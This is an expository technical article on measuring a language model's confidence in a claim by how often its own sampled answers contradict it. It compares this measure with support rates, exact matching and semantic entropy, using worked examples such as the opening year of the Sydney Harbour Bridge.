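# Estimating a language model's confidence in a claim from how often its own sampled answers contradict it

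## Background: sampled answers, claims and contradiction

A large language model is a program that continues text, usually with some randomness. Asked the same question twenty times, it may give twenty differently worded answers, some of which contradict each other. The share of those answers that contradict a claim is an estimate of the claim's contradiction rate, and one minus that rate measures the model's confidence in the claim. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) defined the measure this way in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, building on earlier work that treated consistency between repeated answers as a sign of certainty. They wanted to measure whether models hedge when they should, since models tend to state wrong answers as fluently and firmly as right ones.

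### Responses as random draws

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on the prompt and on the tokens it has already produced. The product of these step-by-step probabilities is the probability of a whole response:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

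Here x is the prompt, y is the response and L is the response's length in tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a function from prompts to probability distributions over strings. The distribution for a given prompt is the response distribution. To sample from it, a program picks the first token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, gets new probabilities for the next token, and repeats this until it draws the end token.

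Most systems let the user adjust how tokens are sampled by setting the temperature, a positive number T. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged. Temperature 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and temperature 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable token.

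Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, and users often select it by setting the temperature to 0. In principle it gives the same answer every time, so there is no variation to measure. That answer may not be the most probable complete response. If one first token has probability 0.6 and six equally likely continuations, and another has probability 0.4 and only one continuation, greedy decoding picks the first token, even though each response that begins with it has probability 0.1 and the response that begins with the other has probability 0.4.

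"The model's distribution" can thus mean either the distribution that the token probabilities define or the one that results after a sampling algorithm has altered them, as Ilia and Aziz (2026) point out in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*. The contradiction rate in its strict sense refers to the unaltered distribution, at temperature 1 and with every token available. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call drawing from this distribution unbiased sampling, and they chose it because greedy decoding and similar procedures introduce their own biases.

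### One claim, many strings

Many strings can make the same claim, so the probability a model gives any one response does not measure its confidence in that claim. For example, suppose a prompt asks when Barack Obama was born, and a poorly informed model has only six possible responses. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Response | Probability | Year given |
|---|---|---|
| "1962" | 0.30 | 1962 |
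| "1961" | 0.25 | 1961 |
| "August 4, 1961" | 0.20 | 1961 |
| "He was born in 1961" | 0.15 | 1961 |
| "I think he was born in 1961" | 0.05 | 1961 |
| "Probably 1955" | 0.05 | 1955 |

The most probable string gives the wrong year. The right year has a total probability of 0.65, but this is split across four wordings, none with a probability above 0.25. Greedy decoding would return "1962" here, even though 70 per cent of sampled answers would contradict it.

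Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named the problem and showed it in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When they asked for the most populous nation in North America and offered "USA" and "Canada" as options, the model gave "USA" the higher probability. When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", a rarer name for the same country, the model gave "Canada" the higher probability.

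The solution is to add the probabilities of all strings that share a meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) illustrate this in *Semantic Uncertainty* with the capital of France. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, then the meaning Paris has probability 0.9. Entropy measures spread and is zero when only one outcome is possible. Here it falls from 0.94 over the three strings to 0.33 over the two meanings, because most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

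Length distorts the probability of a string too. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give a string probability of 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, whether or not the second ten add anything that could be disputed. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, raise practical objections as well. Deployed systems alter the distribution with temperature and with rules that discard unlikely tokens, and it is hard to correct a string's computed probability for these changes. Users also often extract a short answer from a longer text, and the probability of that answer is a sum over all the longer texts that could have contained it, which nobody can compute. They concluded that one should sample answers and examine them.

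### Assertions and the three relations between texts

An assertion, or claim, written a, is one statement that can be true or false, taken from a response with its hedges removed. Yona and colleagues give the example of a response which states that Barack Obama is an American politician and then adds, with an "I think" and an "I'm not sure", that he was born in 1961. The response contains two assertions. The hedges make the second sound less certain but do not change the year it gives, so "I think he was born in 1961" counts as an answer of 1961 in the table above.

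A short answer is a claim only when read with its question. As Kuhn and colleagues note, "Paris." is not a claim on its own. In reply to a question about the capital of France, it means that Paris is the capital. A comparison between two sampled answers therefore has to include the question.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how two such texts, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. There are three possible verdicts. The definitions below follow *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). The examples come from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues showed them to the crowd workers who wrote sentences for that corpus. Each example has the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

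| Relation | If the premise is true, the hypothesis is | Example hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | necessarily true | "There are animals outdoors." |
| Neutral | neither necessarily true nor necessarily false | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." |
| Contradiction | necessarily false | "The pets are sitting on a couch." |

"Necessarily" is looser here than in formal logic. The annotators relied on common sense, and the standard is roughly what an ordinary reader would infer. Entailment can hold in only one direction. A birth on "August 4, 1961" entails a birth in 1961, but a birth in "1961" is neutral towards August 4 because it doesn't specify the day. The order does not matter for contradiction, because the two statements cannot both be true.

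People do not always agree on how to label a pair of sentences. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five labels matched for 98 per cent of pairs, and all five matched for 58 per cent. Agreement, corrected for chance, was highest for contradiction (0.77), followed by entailment (0.72) and neutral (0.60). This gives some support to a measure that depends on contradiction.

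Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether we assume they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. They contradict each other only if both describe the same sinking. If they may describe different boats, the pair is neutral. But always assuming a shared event has absurd results, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict a sentence about somebody's lunch.

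Sampled answers mostly avoid the difficulty because they all answer the same question and so concern the same thing. Ambiguous questions are the exception. Cole and colleagues give the example of a question about where "the new fallout game" takes place, which depends on which game in the series the asker means. Two samples that name different places would seem to contradict each other, even if each is right about the game it refers to. Such questions are common. Cole and colleagues cite a count in which more than half of the queries in NQ-Open, a widely used set of search questions, are underspecified. Yona and colleagues excluded ambiguous questions from their experiments so that the disagreement they measured would come from the model.

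### Replacing a sum with an average

In principle the contradiction rate is a sum: go through every possible response and add up the probabilities of those that contradict the claim. With six responses this is easy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible strings of ten tokens alone, and the sum is out of reach. Monte Carlo estimation replaces it with an average over random draws. For any quantity φ(y) that one can compute from a response,

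Σ φ(y) · p(y | x) ≈ (1/N) · [φ(y₁) + … + φ(y_N)]

where the sum on the left runs over all possible responses, and y₁ to y_N on the right are now N whole responses drawn from the model. No probabilities appear on the right, because likely responses turn up more often and so weight themselves. If φ is 1 for a response that contradicts the claim and 0 for any other, the average is simply the share of contradicting answers. Twenty draws from the Obama table might bring six answers that contradict 1961, for an estimate of 0.30 against a true rate of 0.35. The same device works for other quantities: *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that take audio as input, draws 100 answers to a question and uses the share of correct ones as an estimate of the model's expected accuracy on it. Some quantities suit the method less well. Kuhn and colleagues warn that rare sentences dominate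 the average when the target is an entropy, because their log-probabilities are so large and negative. A contradiction rate avoids that particular trouble, since no single draw can count for more than 1.

### Three meanings of confidence

The word "confidence" can refer to the spread of a model's answers, to the impression its wording makes on a reader, or to the chance that the answer is right. An answer can rate high on one of these and low on another. Suppose a model is asked for Obama's birth year, which is 1961, and answers "possibly 1962" in 95 of 100 samples. Its answers hardly vary, but that answer is tentatively worded and wrong. Suppose another model's samples are split evenly between 1961 and 1962, the widest possible spread over two options. It may still happen to return "He was born in 1961, without question", which is firmly worded and correct.

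Contradiction-based confidence measures the spread of a model's sampled answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), Yona and two co-authors apply this idea to a model's wording, proposing that "I am confident" should mean the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. The answer may still be false. Eikema and colleagues, who trained models to hedge in line with the spread of their own answers, concede that such a model can still be confidently wrong. A model's wording is also not a reliable substitute for measuring the spread. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompting a model to reflect its internal probabilities does not by itself make its stated confidence follow them. Work on faithfulness compares the wording with the spread, while work on calibration compares confidence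 with the facts. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) also draws this distinction.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, distinguish a model's credence in an answer, the probability it would assign to that answer being correct, from how often it generates the answer. Sampling estimates only this frequency. The randomness in the samples comes from the decoding procedure, so treating their spread as the model's confidence, or as doubt about the world, assumes that frequency and credence coincide. Matta and colleagues call this assumption sampling faithfulness and observe that most work in the area makes it tacitly.

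They also gave a Qwen reasoning model questions that take two steps to answer, drew 16 responses to each at temperature 0.5, and measured how far the responses agreed. Once a coherent reasoner has the answer to the first step, it should be at least as sure of the second step as of the whole question. On 31 per cent of the questions, the model's answers agreed more on the whole question than on the second step given the first answer. With only 16 draws, some of these reversals must be noise. The rest mean either that the model's credences are incoherent or that its sampling frequencies do not reflect them, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Rephrasing a prompt without changing its meaning also moved the measured confidence by 0.16 on average. It is therefore safest to read a contradiction rate as a description of how the model would answer the same prompt, in the same words,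 if someone asked again.

Other methods compute confidence from token probabilities, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or train a small classifier on the model's hidden states (the internal activations it computes while processing text). Sampling needs only the text output, which makes it useful for the many commercial models that provide nothing else.

Like sampling, asking a model to state its confidence as a number requires only its text output, but that number is also generated text and may not match the spread of its sampled answers. The methods also give different results in practice. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared several of them on the same 99 trivia questions. A DeepSeek model answered 91 per cent correctly, but the average probability it assigned to its answers being true was only 0.78. The confidence it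 stated with each answer was much closer to its actual accuracy. *MetaFaith* (2025), which studies how to make models hedge faithfully, lists both kinds of self-assessment as alternatives but uses sampling for its main measurements.

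## The contradiction rate and how it is computed

Yona and colleagues defined the measure for a response that makes a single claim. To find a model M's confidence in a claim A, they sample k more answers to the same question, take the claim from each (A₁ to A_k), and count how many of these contradict A:

conf_M(A) = 1 − (1/k) · Σ 1[A contradicts A_i]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not, so the sum counts the samples for which it holds. If 5 of 20 sampled claims contradict A, the confidence is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

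The 2024 paper introduces this formula by describing confidence as the "fraction of sampled assertions that contradict A", but that fraction is the contradiction rate, which the formula subtracts from one. Implementing the description instead of the formula would give a confidence of 0.25 in the case above, and would give the highest confidence to the claims that the model contradicts most. The formula is the version to follow because it fits the paper's explanation that agreement among the samples means high confidence. Yona and colleagues also repeated the formula unchanged in 2026.

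Defined this way, confidence is the outcome of one particular set of draws. A second set of 20 answers would often give a different number, and the definition provides no way to say which of the two is closer to the mark. Eikema and colleagues define confidence instead as a property of the model's distribution:

C(a) = 1 − E[a ⊥ Y | x]

Here x is the prompt, Y is a random answer from the model's distribution for that prompt, and ⊥ stands for "contradicts". E is the expected value, meaning the average over all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Since a ⊥ Y can only be 1 or 0, its expected value is simply the probability that a sampled answer contradicts the claim. This is the true contradiction rate r, so C(a) = 1 − r. It changes only if the model, the prompt or the claim changes. The Monte Carlo estimate replaces the expected value with an average over N sampled answers:

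Ĉ(a) = 1 − (1/N) · ([a ⊥ y₁] + … + [a ⊥ y_N])

In the Obama example, C is 0.65 for 1961, and the twenty draws gave Ĉ = 0.70. The 2024 formula is Ĉ under another name. Distinguishing Ĉ from C lets us ask how far the estimate tends to fall from C and account for errors made by the judge. Averaging an imperfect judge's verdicts estimates the judged rate q, the share of answers that the judge would flag, which may differ from r.

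### The procedure

For a short factual question, the computation has six steps.

1. Generate the response that makes the claim. Yona and colleagues used greedy decoding and asked for an answer of at most one sentence, which keeps most responses to a single claim.
2. Extract the claim and remove its hedges. Yona and colleagues did this with a few-shot prompt, meaning an instruction followed by a handful of solved examples. In one of these, the response begins with "I think" and places an event in season 6, episode 2 of a television series. The extracted claim keeps the episode and drops the "I think". A response that names "either the first or second episode" yields two claims, one for each episode.
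3. Draw N more answers to the same prompt, each independently of the others.
4. Extract the claims from these answers in the same way.
5. Give the judge the question, the claim and one sampled answer, and record whether the claim and the answer contradict each other. Do this for all N answers.
6. Divide the number of contradictions by N and subtract the result from one.

Eikema and colleagues skip the fourth step and compare the claim with the whole text of each sampled answer, counting a contradiction if any statement in it conflicts with the claim. This made little difference in their data because at least 98 per cent of the samples contained only one claim.

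Comparing whole answers brings hedges back into the comparison. Eikema and colleagues were training models to write sentences such as "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us", and a judge can take "almost impossible" as a contradiction of the claim that Michell directed the film. They therefore have the judge rewrite both answers without hedges before giving a verdict. They instruct it in the prompt not to add a negation, so "highly improbable that A" becomes "A", not "not A". Ignoring hedges conflicts with ordinary English when the stated confidence is very low, since most readers would take "it is impossible that he directed it" as a denial. Milder hedges such as "probably" don't cause this problem.

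The number of samples and the choice of judge vary between studies:

| Study | Sampled answers | Judge | What the judge compares with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues, 2024 | 20 | Gemini Ultra, with a prompt | The claim extracted from each answer |
| Eikema and colleagues, building training data | 10 | DeBERTa Large, an NLI classifier | The whole answer |
| Eikema and colleagues, evaluation | 20 | GPT-5, with a prompt | The whole answer |
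| *MetaFaith* | 20 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a prompt | The whole answer |

The judge in *MetaFaith* instead checks whether the sampled answer supports the claim, which is a stricter test than checking that it doesn't contradict the claim. Ilia and Aziz call the measure "semantic confidence" and draw 10 answers at temperature 1.

Eikema and colleagues used two judges because their training data required far more comparisons than their evaluation. For training, they needed a confidence value for each of 10 sampled answers to each of 5,654 questions. To reduce sampling, they compared each answer with the other nine answers to the same question. That makes 90 comparisons per question and about 509,000 for each model they trained, which a small classifier can do on a single graphics processor. The evaluation, with 932 questions and one greedy response to each, was small enough to use GPT-5. Using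 a large prompted model also kept their results comparable with those of 2024.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and its greedy answer is "I believe the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932." Removing the hedge "I believe" leaves the claim a, "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932." The ten sampled answers below are invented.

| | Sampled answer | How it relates to the claim | Contradiction |
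|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "1932" | Same year | 0 |
| 2 | "The opening took place in 1932." | Paraphrase | 0 |
| 3 | "It opened on 19 March 1932." | More detailed, compatible | 0 |
| 4 | "I'm not certain, but probably 1932." | Same year, hedged | 0 |
| 5 | "Some time in the early 1930s." | Less detailed, compatible | 0 |
| 6 | "I'm unable to confirm that date." | Refusal | 0 |
| 7 | "1930" | Rival year | 1 |
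| 8 | "It opened in 1928." | Rival year | 1 |
| 9 | "Possibly 1930." | Rival year, hedged | 1 |
| 10 | "Work began in 1923 and the bridge opened in 1931." | Rival year, with a compatible detail | 1 |

Four of the ten answers contradict the claim, so the estimated contradiction rate is 4/10 = 0.4 and the confidence is Ĉ(a) = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The hedges in answers 4 and 9 do not affect the verdicts. Answer 10 is right about the start of construction, but its opening year conflicts with the claim, and one conflict is enough to make the answer a contradiction. The exact date in answer 3 and the vague one in answer 5 do not contradict the claim, though a test that required the same meaning would count both against it. The calculation does not use the fact that the bridge opened in 1932.

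Both formulas also work for claims that the model's main response didn't make, so the same ten answers give a confidence for each rival year. Six of them contradict 1930 (the four that give 1932, the one that gives 1928 and the one that gives 1931), so its confidence is 0.4. By the same count, 1931 gets 0.3 and 1928 gets 0.2. With the 0.6 for 1932, the four confidences add up to 1.5.

Confidences in competing claims would add up to one if every answer named exactly one year. Here they add up to more, because the answer "early 1930s" is compatible with three of the four years and the refusal is compatible with all of them. Even 1950 gets a confidence of 0.1, which comes entirely from the refusal. C(a) is therefore not the share of probability that the model gives to a.

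### Refusals

The refusal scored 0 because Yona and colleagues instruct the judge in their prompt to return "no contradiction" if either answer is a "canned response", one that avoids the question. In their example, the question is about the top scorer at Manchester United, and one answer is David Beckham while the other is advice to use Google. Eikema and colleagues kept the rule in their own prompt. The rule follows from the definition of contradiction, because a refusal contains no claim about the matter and so cannot conflict with one. In natural language inference, such a pair is classed as neutral.

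The rule can assign high confidence to a claim even when the model usually refuses to answer. Suppose that 15 of 20 sampled answers are refusals and the other 5 agree with the claim. None of the 20 contradicts it, so the confidence is 1 − 0/20 = 1.0, the same as if all 20 had agreed. But if someone asked again, the model would probably refuse, so 1.0 is too high under the meaning that Yona and colleagues proposed for "I am confident".

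The confidence also can't fall below the share of answers that are refusals. If 15 of the 20 answers are refusals and the other 5 all name rivals, the confidence is still 0.75, even though no sample repeats the claim.

One can also drop refusals and divide by the number of answers that remain, count each refusal as half a contradiction, or count it as a full one. The table below applies all four rules to the bridge example and to some invented sets of 20 answers.

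| Sampled answers | No contradiction (the 2024 rule) | Dropped | Half a contradiction | Full contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge example: 1 refusal, 5 compatible, 4 rival | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 10 refusals, 6 compatible, 4 rival | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 15 refusals, 5 compatible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 15 refusals, 5 rival | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 0.00 |
| 20 refusals | 1.00 | undefined | 0.50 | 0.00 |

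The way refusals are counted hardly matters when there is only one in ten answers. With ten refusals and four contradictions in twenty answers, the confidence is 0.80 if refusals count as non-contradictions, 0.60 if they are dropped, and 0.55 if each counts as half a contradiction.

The half point was first used for a different purpose. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), a method for detecting invented facts, asked a language model to judge whether each sentence of a text was supported by other texts sampled for the same prompt. A "yes" scored 0 and a "no" scored 1. About 2 per cent of the judge's outputs were neither, and these scored 0.5, so the half point was meant for cases where the judge gave no usable verdict. *MetaFaith* adopted the same scale and almost the same prompt. A refusal does not support anything, so a judge that takes the question literally should answer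 "no", which counts the refusal as a full contradiction. Two studies can therefore report confidence on the same scale from 0 to 1 but treat the same refusal differently.

Let f be the share of sampled answers that are refusals, and let s be the share of contradictions among the rest. The 2024 rule gives 1 − (1 − f)s. Dropping the refusals gives 1 − s. Scoring them as halves gives 1 − (1 − f)s − f/2, which moves the result towards 0.5 as refusals become more common. Dropping refusals changes the quantity being estimated from the chance that an answer contradicts the claim to the chance that it does so given that the model answers. It also leaves fewer answers to average, only 5 in the case with 15 refusals.

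None of the three formulas distinguishes between reasons for refusing. A model may refuse because it does not know the answer, which is a sign of doubt, or because its developers trained it to refuse questions of that type, which has no bearing on the claim. The most informative practice is to drop the refusals and report f next to the result, because the reader can then calculate what the other rules would have given. Without f, a result of 1.0 could come from twenty identical answers or from no answers at all.

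In the 2024 procedure, a refusal removes a question from the results when it is the main response, because it contains no claim to test, but raises the estimated confidence when it is one of the samples. It is hard to tell how often refusals among the samples affect the estimates, because the published figures cover only main responses. In the 2024 experiments, models avoided the question in 1 per cent of main responses under a plain prompt and in 10 per cent under a prompt that asked them to hedge when uncertain. In *MetaFaith*, which also left these responses out of the scoring, the figure never exceeded 5 per cent. Even if the average is low, refusals probably cluster on the questions a model finds hardest, where a measure of uncertainty is most useful.

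### Cost

Checking one claim takes N sampled answers and N verdicts. Several claims from the same response can be checked against the same N answers, but each claim needs its own verdicts, so checking five claims with N = 20 takes 20 sampled answers and 100 verdicts.

Under the 2024 procedure, one question with a single claim takes 62 calls to a language model: one for the response, one to extract its claim, 20 for the samples, 20 to extract their claims, and 20 for the verdicts. Comparing the claim with whole answers, as Eikema and colleagues do, removes the 20 calls that extract claims from the samples and reduces the total to 42.

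Eikema and colleagues estimate that evaluating one model on one set of about 1,000 questions costs about $25. This covers OpenAI's charges for GPT-5, roughly a tenth of a cent per call. GPT-5 gave 20 verdicts per question, extracted the claim from each main response and scored its wording. The $25 excludes the cost of generating the sampled answers, because the researchers ran those models on their own hardware.

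The cost is small for one evaluation but grows quickly. The 2024 study tested five models with four prompts on two sets of questions, and these 40 combinations would cost about $1,000 at the same rate. The 509,000 comparisons behind the training data would have cost around $600 for each model if GPT-5 had made them. Eikema and colleagues trained models to produce suitable hedges directly, partly because they consider the full procedure too expensive to run each time a user asks a question.

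Long chains of reasoning require even more computation, because each step needs its own set of samples. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) generated 10 continuations of up to 200 tokens for each step they tested and had a judge decide whether each continuation was consistent with the original step. Testing every step took too much computation, so they tested at most 20 per chain, always including the first and last. A single problem could still require up to 200 continuations and 200 verdicts, and they used about 1,000 problems from most of their datasets for each model and prompt.

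## Counting contradictions versus counting agreement

The same twenty answers can give a claim a confidence of 1.0 or 0.05, depending on whether one counts those that repeat the claim word for word, those that mean the same thing, those that imply it, or those that merely don't contradict it. The formulas below use the previous section's notation, plus ⊨ for "entails". The last column applies each formula to the ten invented answers about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, where the claim is that it opened in 1932.

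| Measure | Formula | Bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match rate | (1/N) · Σ [yᵢ = a] | 0.0 |
| Equivalence rate (two-way entailment) | (1/N) · Σ [yᵢ ⊨ a and a ⊨ yᵢ] | 0.3 |
| Support rate S(a) (one-way entailment) | (1/N) · Σ [yᵢ ⊨ a] | 0.4 |
| Contradiction-based confidence Ĉ(a) | 1 − (1/N) · Σ [a ⊥ yᵢ] | 0.6 |

No answer has the same wording as the claim, but three have the same meaning: "1932", its paraphrase and its hedged version. "19 March 1932" entails the claim but adds a day, so it counts as support but not as equivalence. "Early 1930s" and the refusal neither entail nor contradict the claim, and they count only towards Ĉ.

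Exact matching takes little compute and needs no judge. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, recommend it for tasks with a unique, closed-form answer and warn that it penalises small differences in phrasing.

The other three measures need a judge, and many implementations use the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, take an NLI classifier's probabilities of entailment (p_e) and contradiction (p_c) for each pair of texts and average them over both orders:

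entailment score = (1/N) · Σ ½ · (p_e(a, yᵢ) + p_e(yᵢ, a))

non-contradiction score = 1 − (1/N) · Σ ½ · (p_c(a, yᵢ) + p_c(yᵢ, a))

In their version, the model's whole original response replaces a. Averaging over both orders only evens out the classifier's inconsistencies for contradiction, but it changes the measure for entailment, because an answer that entails the claim but isn't entailed by it now counts about half.

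### Compatible answers

Yona and colleagues chose contradiction over two-way entailment because of cases such as a model answering both "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii" when asked where Barack Obama was born. With five answers of each kind, the measures have these values:

| Claim | Equivalence rate | Support rate | Ĉ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in Honolulu, Hawaii | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Obama was born in Hawaii | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

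A model that answered Hawaii half the time and Kenya the other half would also get an equivalence rate of 0.5. Here, though, all ten answers could be true together, and they differ only in how much detail they give. Yona and colleagues add that modern models often give more detail than needed, so such pairs are common in practice.

The support rate is also 1.0 for "Hawaii", but it is only 0.5 for "Honolulu". Whether 0.5 is too low depends on which city the model would have named in the five shorter answers, which the samples don't show. If it would always have said Honolulu, 1.0 is right. But suppose 19 of 20 answers say "Hawaii" and only one says "Honolulu, Hawaii". Ĉ for Honolulu is still 1.0, while the support rate is 0.05. The model may have learned the city but rarely mention it, or it may have made it up once. Asking it directly for the city would show which is true.

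### Different answers that don't conflict

Contradiction-based confidence fails in the opposite way when answers differ without conflicting. Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote the novel *Good Omens* together. Suppose five of ten sampled answers name only Pratchett and the other five name only Gaiman. Read strictly, neither answer rules out the other, so both claims get a confidence of 1.0, even though the model gives each answer only half the time and each claim's support rate is 0.5.

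A score of 1.0 does little harm here because both claims are true, but it does more harm when the model is guessing. Yona and colleagues report two answers to a question about who wrote the screenplay of a film called *Break Up*. A plain prompt produced the name Anne Rapp, and a prompt that encouraged hedging produced Anne Meredith. A strict judge could call the two names compatible because films often have two screenwriters. A judge that assumes one screenwriter per film would call them a contradiction, which seems the better verdict when a model gives two different names.

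Much therefore depends on whether the question has a single correct answer. Yona and colleagues drew half of their questions from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, and kept only those for which the dataset lists one correct answer. They concede that this filter may not be perfect. They kept questions about occupation, and a person can have several occupations. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Katherine Ryan, who is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer, so a model can give different answers about her profession without being wrong.

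When only contradictions are counted, answers that miss the point of the question also count in a claim's favour. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) print ten answers to the question of why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating. They include "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle" and the unfinished "because they were". Few of the ten contradict each other, so an uncertainty score based on contradiction was low. The same score based on entailment was high, which fits the poor answers much better.

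### The gap between support and non-contradiction

A perfect judge puts each sampled answer into exactly one of three classes, provided that the answer does not contradict itself. Let e be the share of answers that entail the claim, n the neutral share and c the share that contradict it. Then e + n + c = 1, and

S(a) = e

Ĉ(a) = 1 − c = e + n

Ĉ(a) − S(a) = n

The support rate can never exceed the contradiction-based confidence, because the gap between them is the neutral share n, which cannot be negative. In the bridge example, n is 0.2. Self-contradictory answers can break this rule because they can count as both support and contradiction. For example, an answer might give the opening year as 1932 in one sentence and 1930 in the next. An imperfect judge can also break the rule if it assesses support and contradiction in separate prompts. A single classifier whose three probabilities sum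 to one cannot, since p_e is then never more than 1 − p_c.

The support rate counts every neutral answer against the claim, while Ĉ counts them all in its favour. Reporting both shows how much the confidence estimate depends on answers that don't address the claim. For the bridge, the range is 0.4 to 0.6. For Honolulu, which one answer in twenty named, it is 0.05 to 1.0, so the samples provide little evidence about the city. If the judge returns all three verdicts, both numbers can be computed from the same set of judgments.

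The inequality also affects comparisons between studies. Because the judge in *MetaFaith* checks for support, its confidence scores should be no higher than those from Yona and colleagues' method for the same claim and sampled answers, and will often be lower.

### Vague claims score higher

Suppose that claim a entails a vaguer claim b, as "born in Honolulu" entails "born in Hawaii". An answer that rules out Hawaii also rules out Honolulu, so every answer that contradicts b contradicts a as well. Similarly, every answer that entails a also entails b. It follows that

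Ĉ(b) ≥ Ĉ(a) and S(b) ≥ S(a)

The equivalence rate has no such ordering, because a vague claim and a precise answer do not mean the same thing. The ten bridge answers give these scores for claims of different precision:

| Claim: the bridge opened … | Ĉ | Support rate |
|---|---|---|
| on 3 June 1932 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| on 19 March 1932 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| in 1932 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| in the 1930s | 0.9 | 0.8 |
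| in the twentieth century | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Probabilities behave the same way. A forecaster should be at least as sure of rain this week as of rain on Tuesday. A model that can reliably give the decade but not the year can also use this property well by naming only the decade, and its high confidence is then justified. Yona and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to give a coarser answer if they were uncertain about the details.

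When someone ranks or trains models by their average confidence, a model can raise its score by making claims that hardly anything could contradict. To guard against this, one can compare only claims with the same level of detail, or report how informative the answers are alongside their confidence.

Contradiction-based confidence has a further weakness when the sampled answers, rather than the claim, are vague. In the table, "19 March 1932" scores as high as "1932", though only one answer gives the day. The invented date of 3 June appears in none of the ten answers, so its support rate is 0.0, but its contradiction-based score is 0.5 because five answers are too vague to contradict it. A model that adds false details to its main response but leaves them out of most samples would look more confident in those details than it is.

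### Semantic entropy

All the measures so far give a number for one claim. Semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings from the capital-of-France example, gives one number for the whole question. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal applied it to detecting hallucinations in a paper in *Nature* the following year. To compute it, one sorts the answers into clusters so that those in the same cluster entail each other, and then measures how evenly the answers are spread over the clusters:

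SE = − Σ P(K) · log P(K)

The sum runs over all clusters K. In the original version, P(K) comes from the model's token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan use a version that needs only text, in which P(K) is the share of answers in the cluster. The entropy then reaches its maximum, log N, if all N answers differ in meaning. Bouchard and Chauhan convert the entropy to a confidence score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by log N and subtracting the result from 1.

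The table below uses natural logarithms and three invented sets of ten answers to a question about a birth year.

| Answers | Ĉ for 1961 | Ĉ for 1962 | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six 1961, four 1962 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Four 1961, six 1962 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Six 1961, one each of 1955, 1960, 1962 and 1963 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.23 |

For the set with six answers of 1961 and four of one other year, the entropy is −(0.6 · log 0.6 + 0.4 · log 0.4) = 0.67. The entropy would be the same if the two years were swapped, so it doesn't show which year the model gives more often. Contradiction-based confidence does, but it is 0.6 for 1961 whether the other four answers agree on one year or give four different years. This difference suggests whether the model has learned two conflicting dates, as when the four agree, or is guessing, as when they all differ.

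Semantic entropy also has the Hawaii problem because it relies on two-way entailment. Five answers of "Honolulu, Hawaii" and five of "Hawaii" form two clusters, with an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two clusters. Clustering also assumes that if answer A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Lin and colleagues point out that a classifier's judgments may not follow this rule. Entropy also tends to be too low when it is computed from only a few answers.

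Lin and colleagues distinguish "uncertainty", a property of the question, from "confidence", a property of one answer. One of their confidence scores is the average similarity between an answer and all the sampled answers. If similarity is measured as one minus the probability of contradiction, this score is nearly the same as Ĉ. In their experiments, scores of this type predicted the correctness of individual answers better than scores for the whole question did. This is expected when answers to the same question differ in quality, because a score for the whole question is the same for every answer.

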